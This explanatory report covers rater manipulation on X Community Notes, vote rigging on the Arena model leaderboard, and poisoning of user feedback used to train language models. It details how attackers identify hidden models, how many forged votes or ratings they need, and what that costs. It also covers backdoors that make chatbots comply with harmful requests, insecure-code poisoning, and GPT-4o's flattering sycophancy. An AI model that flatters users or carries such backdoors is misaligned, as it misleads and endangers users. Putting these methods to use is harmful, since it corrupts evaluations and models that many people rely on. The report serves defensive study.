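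Suppressing a whole viewpoint takes far more raters than changing one note. In a simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters had to make up about 20 per cent of all raters to suppress every helpful note with the leaning they targeted. Other notes were unaffected. As the group grew, fewer notes with the targeted leaning were displayed, which X could notice.

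### Notes written by AI and trained on ratings

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, which human contributors rate like any others. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts by March 2026, or 7.4 per cent of all notes written in that period. X's own AI, the Community Writer, then grew quickly. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones, according to the company's own team in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

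R Street found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. AI writers aren't necessarily better, though, because they choose different posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) field-tested a single AI writer and found that 13.07 per cent of its notes were displayed, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human notes in the sample. The AI's notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings.

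Ratings also affect how many notes AI writers can propose and how they revise them. X sets an AI account's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, as a share of all its recent notes. An account with a 10 per cent hit rate can propose 50 notes a day, and one with a 20 per cent hit rate can propose 500. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a more collaborative format, in which an AI drafts a note at a contributor's request and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions.

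*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed going further with "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which would train a language model to write notes, using the note intercept as its reward. This is a form of preference tuning, in which people's judgements of a model's outputs guide its training. X has since trained models on community ratings. The Community Writer includes CN Grok, a version of xAI's Grok model trained further on what contributors previously found helpful. Another specially trained Grok model predicts whether raters will accept a draft and rejects those likely to fail. Miller and colleagues do not say whether the note intercept served as the reward.

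A forged consensus could therefore affect more than the note it targets. If X failed to detect it, the note could become an example of good writing in the next round of training. Even without retraining, a campaign that got several notes on a subject rejected might lead one of the Community Writer's filters to block similar drafts, because the filter compares each draft with the Community Writer's 100 most recent accepted notes and 100 most recent rejected or deleted ones.

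The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few hostile accounts that rated a new note first might get it deleted before others saw it. Miller and colleagues measured how well the deletion model predicts a note's final status, not how well it resists people trying to trigger it. Nobody has reported either kind of attack on the Community Writer.

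### Missing notes and slow verdicts

Bridging seems to be good at keeping bad notes off posts. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after X attached a note. People who distrust professional fact-checkers may also accept a correction more readily if people on their own side endorsed it.

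The drawback of requiring agreement is that most notes never appear. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that, in data up to March 2025, X displayed 11.97 per cent of the notes that called a post misleading, rejected 2.81 per cent and reached no verdict on the rest. Many of the undisplayed notes may be poor or unnecessary, but notes on divisive subjects were displayed less often than others in all four elections studied.

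| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, X displayed 39 per cent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. People on both sides dislike being cheated, but a correction about an election usually helps one side. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false claim spread that a candidate had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that dozens of people wrote corrections and X displayed none of them. In October 2026 the monitoring company NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the false posts it had collected about the US midterm elections, and said that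 93.1 per cent of the false claims went unflagged, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* in The Straits Times.

An attacker who wants to keep an accurate correction hidden on a divisive subject may not need to do anything, because ordinary partisans will withhold their agreement. Raising the threshold to stop forged notes would hide even more genuine ones.

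AI writers have an incentive to avoid divisive subjects. Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes an election bot whose developer added health topics to increase its output. Raters approved notes about the causes of body odour, for example, but reacted badly to notes about the safety of COVID vaccines. A model trained on these ratings could also learn to avoid divisive subjects, because it would be rewarded for what both sides accept, which isn't always what is accurate.

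Speed is a separate problem, and AI may help with it. Between January and March 2025, the median time to approval for displayed notes was 4 hours 47 minutes from submission and 15 hours 17 minutes from the original post. The gap suggests much of the delay came before anyone had written the note. The Community Writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts where both it and another writer proposed notes that they did not later delete. However, AI can't supply the human ratings, and X's protections against manipulation may require more of them.

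### One line of disagreement

The model places everyone on a single axis, although people disagree in many ways. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared that axis with political positions estimated from whom people follow on X. In each of the 13 countries they studied, the model's axis matched the country's main political divide, even when they accounted for attitudes towards elites. This is good evidence that the axis does not simply reflect American politics in other countries.

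It still does little for a minority whose disagreement is unrelated to that divide. In the earlier example, 90 people praised an app that ten blind users could not operate. If both groups are evenly spread across the political axis, and those who praised the app rate it 1 while the blind users rate it 0, the average rating is 0.9. With the worked case's numbers, the intercept is (0.9 − 0.34)/1.15, or 0.49, which is well above the threshold.

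Adding axes might help X detect such groups and would force an attacker to imitate several kinds of disagreement at once. But Selvam and colleagues warn that the extra axes could represent differences in writing style, tone or humour. X would then require agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't, and a useful note could stay hidden because only one of those groups liked it.

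## Vote-based leaderboards of AI models

Arena, the best-known public leaderboard of AI models, treats all voters alike, whereas Community Notes tries to work out who usually disagrees with whom. For protection, Arena relies on hiding the models' names until people have voted. Voters who can't tell which company's model wrote an answer should be unable to favour that company.

### Anonymous battles and the Bradley-Terry model

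Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and became Arena in January 2026. At that time, the company reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. Far fewer conversations end in a vote. In April 2026, the text leaderboard showed about 5.8 million votes on 339 models, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

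In a battle on Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two randomly chosen models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes cast after the names appear do not count, and invites people to vote as often as they like. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often.

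Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one number based on pairwise wins and losses. If models A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the probability that a voter prefers A is

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1,450 and B 1,400. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is 0.75, so *P*, A's chance of winning, is 1/1.75, or 57 per cent. A lead of 10 points gives A only a 51.4 per cent chance, while a lead of 400 gives it 91 per cent. The software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If two models have been compared only with each other, the fitted gap between them is 400 log₁₀(wins/losses), so 60 wins and 40 losses put the winner about 70 points ahead.

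### Recognising a hidden model

Hiding the names works only if voters can't recognise the models in other ways. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 22 models from the leaderboard. Arena's developers took part in the research, and all the attacks were simulated offline.

Asking a model to identify itself was crude but effective. The best question worked more than 90 per cent of the time for every model, although the answer usually gave only the family, such as Llama, and not the version. Arena already discarded votes from conversations that mentioned a model's name, so this method would rarely have worked there.

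The researchers had more success identifying models by their writing. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 200 prompts in several categories. For each prompt, they trained a simple classifier to separate a target model's answers from the other models' answers. Using only the length of an answer, the classifiers were right 63 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Counting how often each word appeared in an answer raised accuracy to between 92 and 96 per cent on ordinary English prompts. With the best choice of prompts, such as mathematics problems or questions in other languages, accuracy exceeded 95 per cent for most models.

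Someone who wants to demote a competitor's model on Arena usually has to build a classifier to recognize its answers. A company that wants to promote its own model can recognize its answers more easily. It can record every answer its service produces and check whether one of the answers on Arena matches, or train the model to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text.

### How many votes it takes to change a rank

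Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated the votes needed using 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 Arena users. Their simulated attacker voted for or against the target whenever the classifier seemed to recognise it, and abstained otherwise. They recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, counting each prompt the attacker submitted as an interaction whether or not a vote followed.

| Change in rank | Target's existing votes | Forged votes | Interactions |
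|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because the target model rarely appears. Each battle uses two of the 129 models, so if all are equally likely to be chosen, the target appears in about 1.6 per cent of battles (2/129). The attacker must therefore submit about 65 prompts for each chance to vote on it. At that rate, 557 votes take about 36,000 prompts, close to the simulated figure.

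The vote counts probably leave out votes that the attacker would cast by mistake. The simulation assumed that the classifier had a 5 per cent error rate. If that rate applied to each answer separately, the classifier would wrongly attribute at least one of the two answers to the target in nearly 10 per cent of battles, and about six in seven detections would be false. The attacker would then cast thousands of votes for models that merely resembled the target. A stricter classifier would avoid most of these mistakes but would also fail to recognise the target more often.

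A target with many existing votes tends to be harder to move, as with the third-placed model. The distance to its neighbours also matters, since the fourth-placed model fell to fifth after only 163 forged votes. Low-ranked models needed about 30 per cent as many votes as high-ranked ones to climb a few places, but climbing from 129th to 125th brings little publicity.

An attacker needs far fewer interactions if the site shows the target more often. The Decoder reports on a study that found maximum sampling rates above 34 per cent for models from Google and OpenAI, though LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. At 34 per cent, an attacker would need about 9,200 interactions, instead of 206,000, to get 3,127 chances to vote on the target. Showing new and leading models more often helps Arena rate them accurately, but it also gives attackers more chances to vote on the models they are most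 likely to care about. The extra honest votes only partly offset this because they take time to accumulate.

### Moving a model without voting on it

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can promote a model by voting in battles where it does not appear. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the ratings together, so a vote on any two models can also change the position of a third.

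Suppose, for example, that the target has won 60 of 100 battles against model A, a rival has won 62 of 100 against model B, and A and B have each won 50 of their 100 battles against each other. No other pairs have met. The target is 70 points above A, the rival is 85 points above B, and A and B are tied, so the rival leads the target by 15. An attacker then adds ten votes for A over B. A has now won 60 of its 110 battles against B, which puts it 400 log₁₀(60/50), or 32 points, above B. The target rises with A and now leads the rival by 17 points, although neither the target nor the rival appeared in the ten added battles.

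On the real leaderboard, each model has been compared with many others, so one vote changes much less. An attacker can still gain by voting in every battle for whichever result helps the target most. Often this means voting against the model ranked just above the target in a battle that doesn't include the target. To do this, the attacker has to identify all the models instead of just the target.

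Min and colleagues compared the two strategies on about 1.7 million historical votes, initially assuming that the attacker always knew which models were answering. Over 20,000 new battles, voting only in battles that included the target model raised it by an average of four places, while voting in every battle raised it by about ten.

The comparison changes if one counts only the votes the attacker casts. An attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent casts about 310 votes in 20,000 battles, or roughly 80 for each place gained, while an attacker who votes in every battle casts about 2,000 per place. Voting in every battle saves time and prompts but leaves far more dishonest votes for the platform to find.

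The table gives the number of places gained in three of the researchers' harder tests. One version of the full strategy needs the voting history, and the other needs only the public ratings.

| Strategy | 20,000 other votes arrive | Names hidden in half of battles | Target never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only on the target | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Vote in every battle, using the voting history | 10 | 4 | 5 |
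| Vote in every battle, using public ratings | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The last column shows that an attacker can promote a model without voting on it. Even 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gains in the first column by at most one place.

In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise all the models. The attack that used the voting history raised the target model about five places on average, and the one that used only public ratings raised it nearly three. Voting only on the target raised it fewer than two places, even with perfect recognition. Arena publishes part of its voting data so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard, but this data also gives an attacker some of the information needed for the attack that uses voting history.

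### Rankings that depend on a few honest votes

A ranking can be fragile even if every vote is honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They could not try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the top model.

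| Source of the results | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human voters | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

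On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the ranking method assigns them a very low probability. In the Elo system, a similar method used in chess, a player expected to win 90 per cent of the time loses nine times as many points from a defeat as they gain from a win.

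An attacker couldn't carry out this removal through the voting page, because visitors can't delete other people's votes and only a search of the whole record would reveal which two to delete. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The two-vote figure therefore measures how close the top models were. The difficulty of manipulating the ranking depends on how many votes an attacker must add, in battles that the site chooses. In simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, which used a larger set of votes, closing even the gap between first and second place took hundreds of votes.

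Fragility and manipulation also need different remedies. To reduce fragility, Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that separate good models from bad ones, and checking the quality of votes. They think expert judges and carefully written questions probably explain why MT-bench was so stable. Better prompts would not stop someone with a thousand accounts, however. A log-in requirement is aimed at that problem, but it would not help separate two models that are almost equally good. The two problems are still related, because a near tie makes an attack easier by leaving the attacker a smaller gap to close.

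Careless voting falls between the two problems because it adds misleading votes that nobody planned. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10 per cent of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Developers can also benefit from chance, because Arena lets them test several unreleased versions of a model under code names before deciding which to publish. The version with the highest score may be the best, or it may have received more favorable votes by chance. Arena therefore marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release.

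### The cost of an attack

Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack with a longer version of the formula given earlier for fake endorsements. If an attacker needs *N* interactions and each account may make at most *L*, the cost is

⌈*N*/*L*⌉*a* + *Ne* + *d*

Here *a* is the price of an account, *e* is the price of an interaction and *d* is the one-off cost of the classifier. The brackets mean *N*/*L* is rounded up. The researchers put *d* at no more than $440, because they used 200 prompts and estimated that collecting answers from 30 models would cost about $2.20 per prompt. Without defences, one account is enough and each interaction is practically free, so the attack costs about $440.

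The table adds a rate limit and a CAPTCHA for each interaction. Solving each CAPTCHA costs half a cent, the highest commercial price mentioned earlier. An account costs either a dollar or ten cents, which is about the price of a phone verification for X or Instagram.

| Defence | Accounts for 35,000 interactions | Cost of moving 1st to 2nd | Cost of moving 5th to 1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 | $440 |
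| 100 interactions per account, at $0.10 | 350 | $650 | $1,676 |
| 10 interactions per account, at $0.10 | 3,500 | $965 | $3,530 |
| 10 interactions per account, at $1 | 3,500 | $4,115 | $22,070 |

Neither a strict limit nor an expensive account achieves much alone. At ten cents an account, cutting the limit from 100 interactions to ten adds only $315 to the cost of the cheaper attack. Even $22,070 is a small sum for a company that expects first place to bring it publicity.

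The table treats *L* as a limit on the whole attack. If the limit were ten per day instead, an attacker who waits 30 days would need only 117 accounts. Honest votes that arrive in the meantime would probably offer little protection, since they only slightly reduced the gains in Min and colleagues' test.

A strict limit would affect few honest people, since the users in the simulation data cast an average of 3.5 votes each. But some people vote far more, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* records one session with 118 votes. A lifetime limit of ten would exclude some of the site's most enthusiastic voters, while a daily limit of ten would only slow them down.

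A CAPTCHA or similar barrier costs an attacker over 60 times as much if it comes before every prompt rather than only before every vote, because an attacker who votes only when the target model appears discards more than 98 per cent of the battles. A CAPTCHA on each of the 35,000 prompts adds $175 to the attack, while one on each of the 557 votes adds less than $3. Honest visitors would also find a barrier before every prompt more annoying, because many of them chat without voting.

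Huang, Nasr and colleagues also suggest rejecting repeated prompts or giving their votes less weight. Their classifier works only on the prompt it was trained on, so an attacker would have to train a new one for each prompt. At $2.20 per prompt, 35,000 prompts would cost $77,000. But Min and colleagues trained a more general classifier in a few hours on two graphics processors, and it picked the right model out of 25 about 79 per cent of the time on prompts it had never seen. When they tested it on answers to new prompts from three models on the real site, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30. Requiring new prompts therefore stops an attacker who relies on a single-prompt classifier, but not one with a more general classifier, and it has little effect on a company that can match answers against its own records.

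### Testing an account's votes

A platform can also look for accounts whose votes differ too much from everyone else's. The test that Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose starts with the probability that an honest user would cast each vote. It multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood *L*(*x*) of the account's whole record, and calculates

*T* = −2 ln *L*(*x*)

*T* is large when the votes are surprising. The platform simulates many honest users with as many votes as the account and flags it if fewer than 1 per cent of them have a *T* at least as large.

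As a simplified example, suppose honest voters prefer a certain model in 40 per cent of its battles, and an account votes for it six times out of six. The likelihood of those votes is 0.4⁶, or 0.004, and *T* is 11. Only 0.4 per cent of honest users would vote that way, so the test flags the account. After five votes, that share would still have been just over 1 per cent.

This version of the test works less well for popular models. If honest voters prefer a model in 60 per cent of its battles, an honest user's most likely record over six battles is six votes for it. *T* is then as low as possible, so the test does not flag the account. To catch someone who promotes a model near the top, the platform would also have to flag accounts that vote for the favourite too consistently.

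An attacker has to decide what to do in battles that don't include the target model. In experiments by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, voting at random exposed the attacker, because random votes often favour models that most people dislike. The attacker easily avoided detection by voting for whichever model ranked higher on the public leaderboard. Few of the account's votes involved the target, so most of them then agreed with those of honest users.

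Min and colleagues got a similar result with their own strategy. When the version that used the voting history cast about 20 per cent of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent and the attacker lost less than 15 per cent of the places gained. The version that used public ratings was hard to detect even without this change.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues' reply is to publish slightly wrong ratings. The platform adds random noise to the public scores and keeps the true ones private. An attacker who copies the public ranking also copies its errors, whereas honest voters judge the answers and follow the true ratings more closely. The platform then compares how well the two rankings explain an account's votes, using the ratio

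Λ = probability under the published ranking / probability under the true ranking

Suppose A's true rating is 20 points above B's, but the public leaderboard shows B 20 points above A. Honest voters choose B 47 per cent of the time, while the published ratings imply 53 per cent. A single vote for B gives a likelihood ratio Λ of only 1.12, which is very weak evidence. If an account chooses B in 40 out of 40 such battles, Λ reaches about 100.

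More noise makes attackers easier to catch, but it also puts more models in the wrong place on the public leaderboard, making it less useful to people who want to know how the models rank. If every user saw different noise, an attacker with many accounts could average the scores and recover something close to the true ones. Secret ratings would also conflict with Arena's policy of letting anyone audit the leaderboard with published code and data.

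Like the detectors described earlier, either test would also flag many honest people. At a threshold of 1 per cent, it could flag nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the simulation data.

Min and colleagues also tried filtering individual votes. Their filter discards a vote for the weaker model if the existing ratings put the stronger model's chance of winning above a set threshold. With the threshold at 70 per cent, attackers who voted in every battle still raised their target model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a more lenient threshold of 90 per cent. The filter also discards honest votes. If one model really wins 75 per cent of its battles against another, deleting the other 25 per cent makes it appear to win every time. It would also be hard for an underrated new model to climb the leaderboard, because the filter would remove many of the votes in its favour.

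### Known attempts and current defences

In January 2025 Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, according to a note in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper. The results above therefore show that an attack is feasible on historical votes, not that anyone has carried one out on the site. The simulated attackers also did not face all of the live site's defences.

An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged Arena votes with a script and made money by betting on the ranking. Arena's developers responded that a simple script would not get past their defences. The original post has disappeared, and outsiders can't verify either account. Still, people who bet on the ranking may want to change it even if they have no model to promote.

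Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no removal of forged votes between late April and October 2026. This is weak evidence that there were none, because Arena may discard such votes without recording it.

Before the research began, Arena had Cloudflare bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues disclosed the weakness in August 2024 and reported that Arena was adding log-ins and Google's reCAPTCHA. These measures mainly stop casual attackers, given the prices of accounts and CAPTCHA-solving described earlier.

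Arena has since increased the number of honest votes, which makes forged ones less influential. In March 2026 it began turning 10 per cent of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena estimates both biases as extra terms in the Bradley-Terry model and removes them from the ratings. It can do this because it knows which answer was on the left and which company made each model, but it has no label showing which votes are forged.

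Another leaderboard, Agent Arena, relies less on votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly by what people do during a task, such as downloading the finished file, asking the agent to try again or expressing disapproval. Faking these signals takes more work than clicking a button, but anyone who controls an account can still do it.

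## User feedback that trains language models

Some developers train language models on the ratings that users give to answers in chat services, so forged ratings can change the answers everyone gets. Forged leaderboard votes, which imitate the same kind of judgement, change a model's score but not the model itself.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

When someone clicks thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, the service can log the prompt, the answer, the rating and the account that gave it. If the service showed two answers and asked which was better, it can log a preferred answer and a rejected one. Before training, the developer can filter out spam, duplicates and private details, and choose which remaining records to use. If the developer also deletes the account names, perhaps for privacy, it can no longer tell 200 satisfied people from one person who rated 200 answers.

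Many developers then train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will like. Like Arena's ratings, its scores come from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to recorded preferences, but each score applies to one answer, not a whole chatbot. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rating can therefore affect answers to questions that nobody rated.

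Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It scores an answer by β log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the model in training would write the answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. Training then raises the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does something similar with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. After either kind of training, the developer tests the new model and decides whether to release it.

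### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users, and gives each signal a weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on popularity, the honest answer scores 0.80 overall and the flattering one 0.66. With equal weights, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something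 similar happened with the update. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs data may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

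The episode involved no attacker, but it is good evidence that thumbs ratings influence a widely used model and can help push it in a direction its developer did not want. It is of little use for estimating how many forged ratings an attacker would need, because the ratings came from a great many ordinary users and leaned the same way.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Such trials measure thumbs ratings among other things, so users' preference for agreeable answers, which had skewed the training, could also have inflated the trial results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday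 began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

### Teaching a model falsehoods by prompting and rating

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests whether a single ordinary user can deliberately change a model. The attacker can write prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers or alter the training data in any other way.

This attacker can reward the false answer only when the model gives it, and a thumbs-up has almost no effect if the model always gives it already. In a simplified case with two possible answers, let *p* be the probability of the false one. The attacker can reward it with probability *p*, and the reward pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − *p*. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and only about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99.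 A thumbs-down on the true answer adds the same amount on average.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the response if it is false and disapproves if it is true. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43 per cent of the time, and two smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta, gave it 47 and 68 per cent of the time. In a stronger version, the attacker also includes the plain question in the prompt, so that the model learns to associate the false answer with that question.

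The main results come from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with KTO on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of them poisoned and the rest from a public set of ordinary preferences. They built the poisoned records themselves to simulate a user's feedback log. For comparison, they also tested an attacker with privileged access by placing false answers to plain questions directly in the training data. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer when nobody asked it to choose at random.

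| What the attacker tried to teach | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, with privileged access | 97% | 93% |
| An invented animal, by prompting and rating | 51% | No clear effect |
| The same, with the plain question in the prompt | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news, by prompting and rating | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code, by prompting and rating | 53% | 60% |

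Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5 per cent of the time and the false financial news 34 per cent of the time. Its general ability hardly changed. On a shortened version of a standard exam for language models, it scored 63.2 per cent before the privileged attack, 62.9 per cent after it, and about 60 per cent after the ordinary user's attack. A small decline might not show up on a short exam, and a developer who relied on one would see nothing wrong.

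The results for open questions matter more in practice, because people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. For the invented animal and the false news, the model went back to its old answers even in tests with up to 5,000 examples, 40 per cent of them poisoned. It gave the false answer only when the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 examples, and then in 16 per cent of cases. Teaching the model to write insecure code was much easier. The attacker wanted it to write code that switches off a check protecting connections to websites. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack worked because the model could already write such code, so training only had to make it do so more often.

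The attack was also much less effective under DPO, where the same data produced a reported effect of 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but it is far below the 51 and 65 per cent in the table. They provide strong evidence that prompting and rating can change a small model, but weaker evidence that an ordinary user could make it state new falsehoods in normal conversation.

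### What a large provider and many accounts would change

If a provider trains on a million ratings, attackers would need 100,000 false ones to match the 10 per cent share in the main experiment. The researchers also tried smaller shares. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, a share of about 1 per cent, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time in multiple-choice questions. Among a million ratings, the same 100 examples would be 0.01 per cent. The researchers did not test that case or models as large as those behind the main chat services, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

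One safeguard is to discard ratings of answers whose wording the prompt specified. The random-choice prompts would be fairly easy to recognise, but an attacker could vary them. Hillel and colleagues found that several wordings worked.

A provider also doesn't have to train on every rating. If it uses one in 20, an attacker who wants 200 false ratings in the training data has to submit about 4,000. One account could submit them all if the provider sets no limit, but if it accepts at most ten ratings per account, the attacker needs 400 accounts. On some platforms, verifying an account costs ten cents, so 400 would cost $40.

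Besides getting around the limit, coordinated accounts can each rate ordinary answers honestly, so that false ratings make up a small part of each account's record. They can also ask about the same subject in different words and in different weeks. If the provider trusts a judgement only when several people share it, a group of fake accounts can supply the agreement that a single account cannot. But a group also leaves more evidence, since hundreds of accounts asking about the same invented animal look suspicious. The data in *LLM Hypnosis* has prompts, answers and ratings but no accounts, so the study does not measure any of these effects.

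### From "surprisingly robust" to efficient poisoning

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The annotator's aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the secret word. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data, or 212 examples, was enough to corrupt a reward model. On prompts with the secret word, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the safe answer higher fell from 73 to 42.5 per cent.

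The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. The backdoor took hold only when about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, for models of both 7 and 13 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the annotator cannot choose the model's answers, and the reward model rates them. Rando and Tramèr called the process "surprisingly robust" and thought that 5 per cent might be impractical for an attacker. They suggested that it is robust because honest annotators disagree so often that the method has to tolerate false labels anyway. The 5 per cent figure is for a backdoor that works on any harmful request, and one limited to the subject of murder needed only 3 per cent.

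A year later, in *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attack closer to advertising, meant to make a model bring up a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They assumed a more powerful attacker, who writes entire answers and adds them to a public dataset that developers download. They added 3,500 pairs of answers to 349,000 in one dataset and 2,000 to 44,000 in another. The poisoned reward models preferred the planted answers to the originally preferred ones in 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the sentiment, and were as accurate as before on ordinary pairs.

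Baumgärtner and colleagues then had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the language model on those answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. In ten of the twelve positive cases, at least 95 per cent of the top-ranked answers mentioned the target favourably, even when the question was unrelated. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3 per cent or less. The larger dataset takes its preferences from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit, so an attacker might be able to poison similar data by casting fake votes on the site, without editing the dataset directly.

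More recent work examines which labels an attacker should flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified form of DPO called log-linear, in which a model scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Let **v** be the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected answer. If the model predicts the recorded preference with probability *P*, that example pushes the model's weights by β(1 − *P*) in the direction of **v**. With the label reversed, the example pushes them by β*P* in the opposite direction. The flip therefore changes the push by β(1 − *P*) + β*P* = β, whatever *P* is, so the attacker can work out the effect of each flip before training begins.

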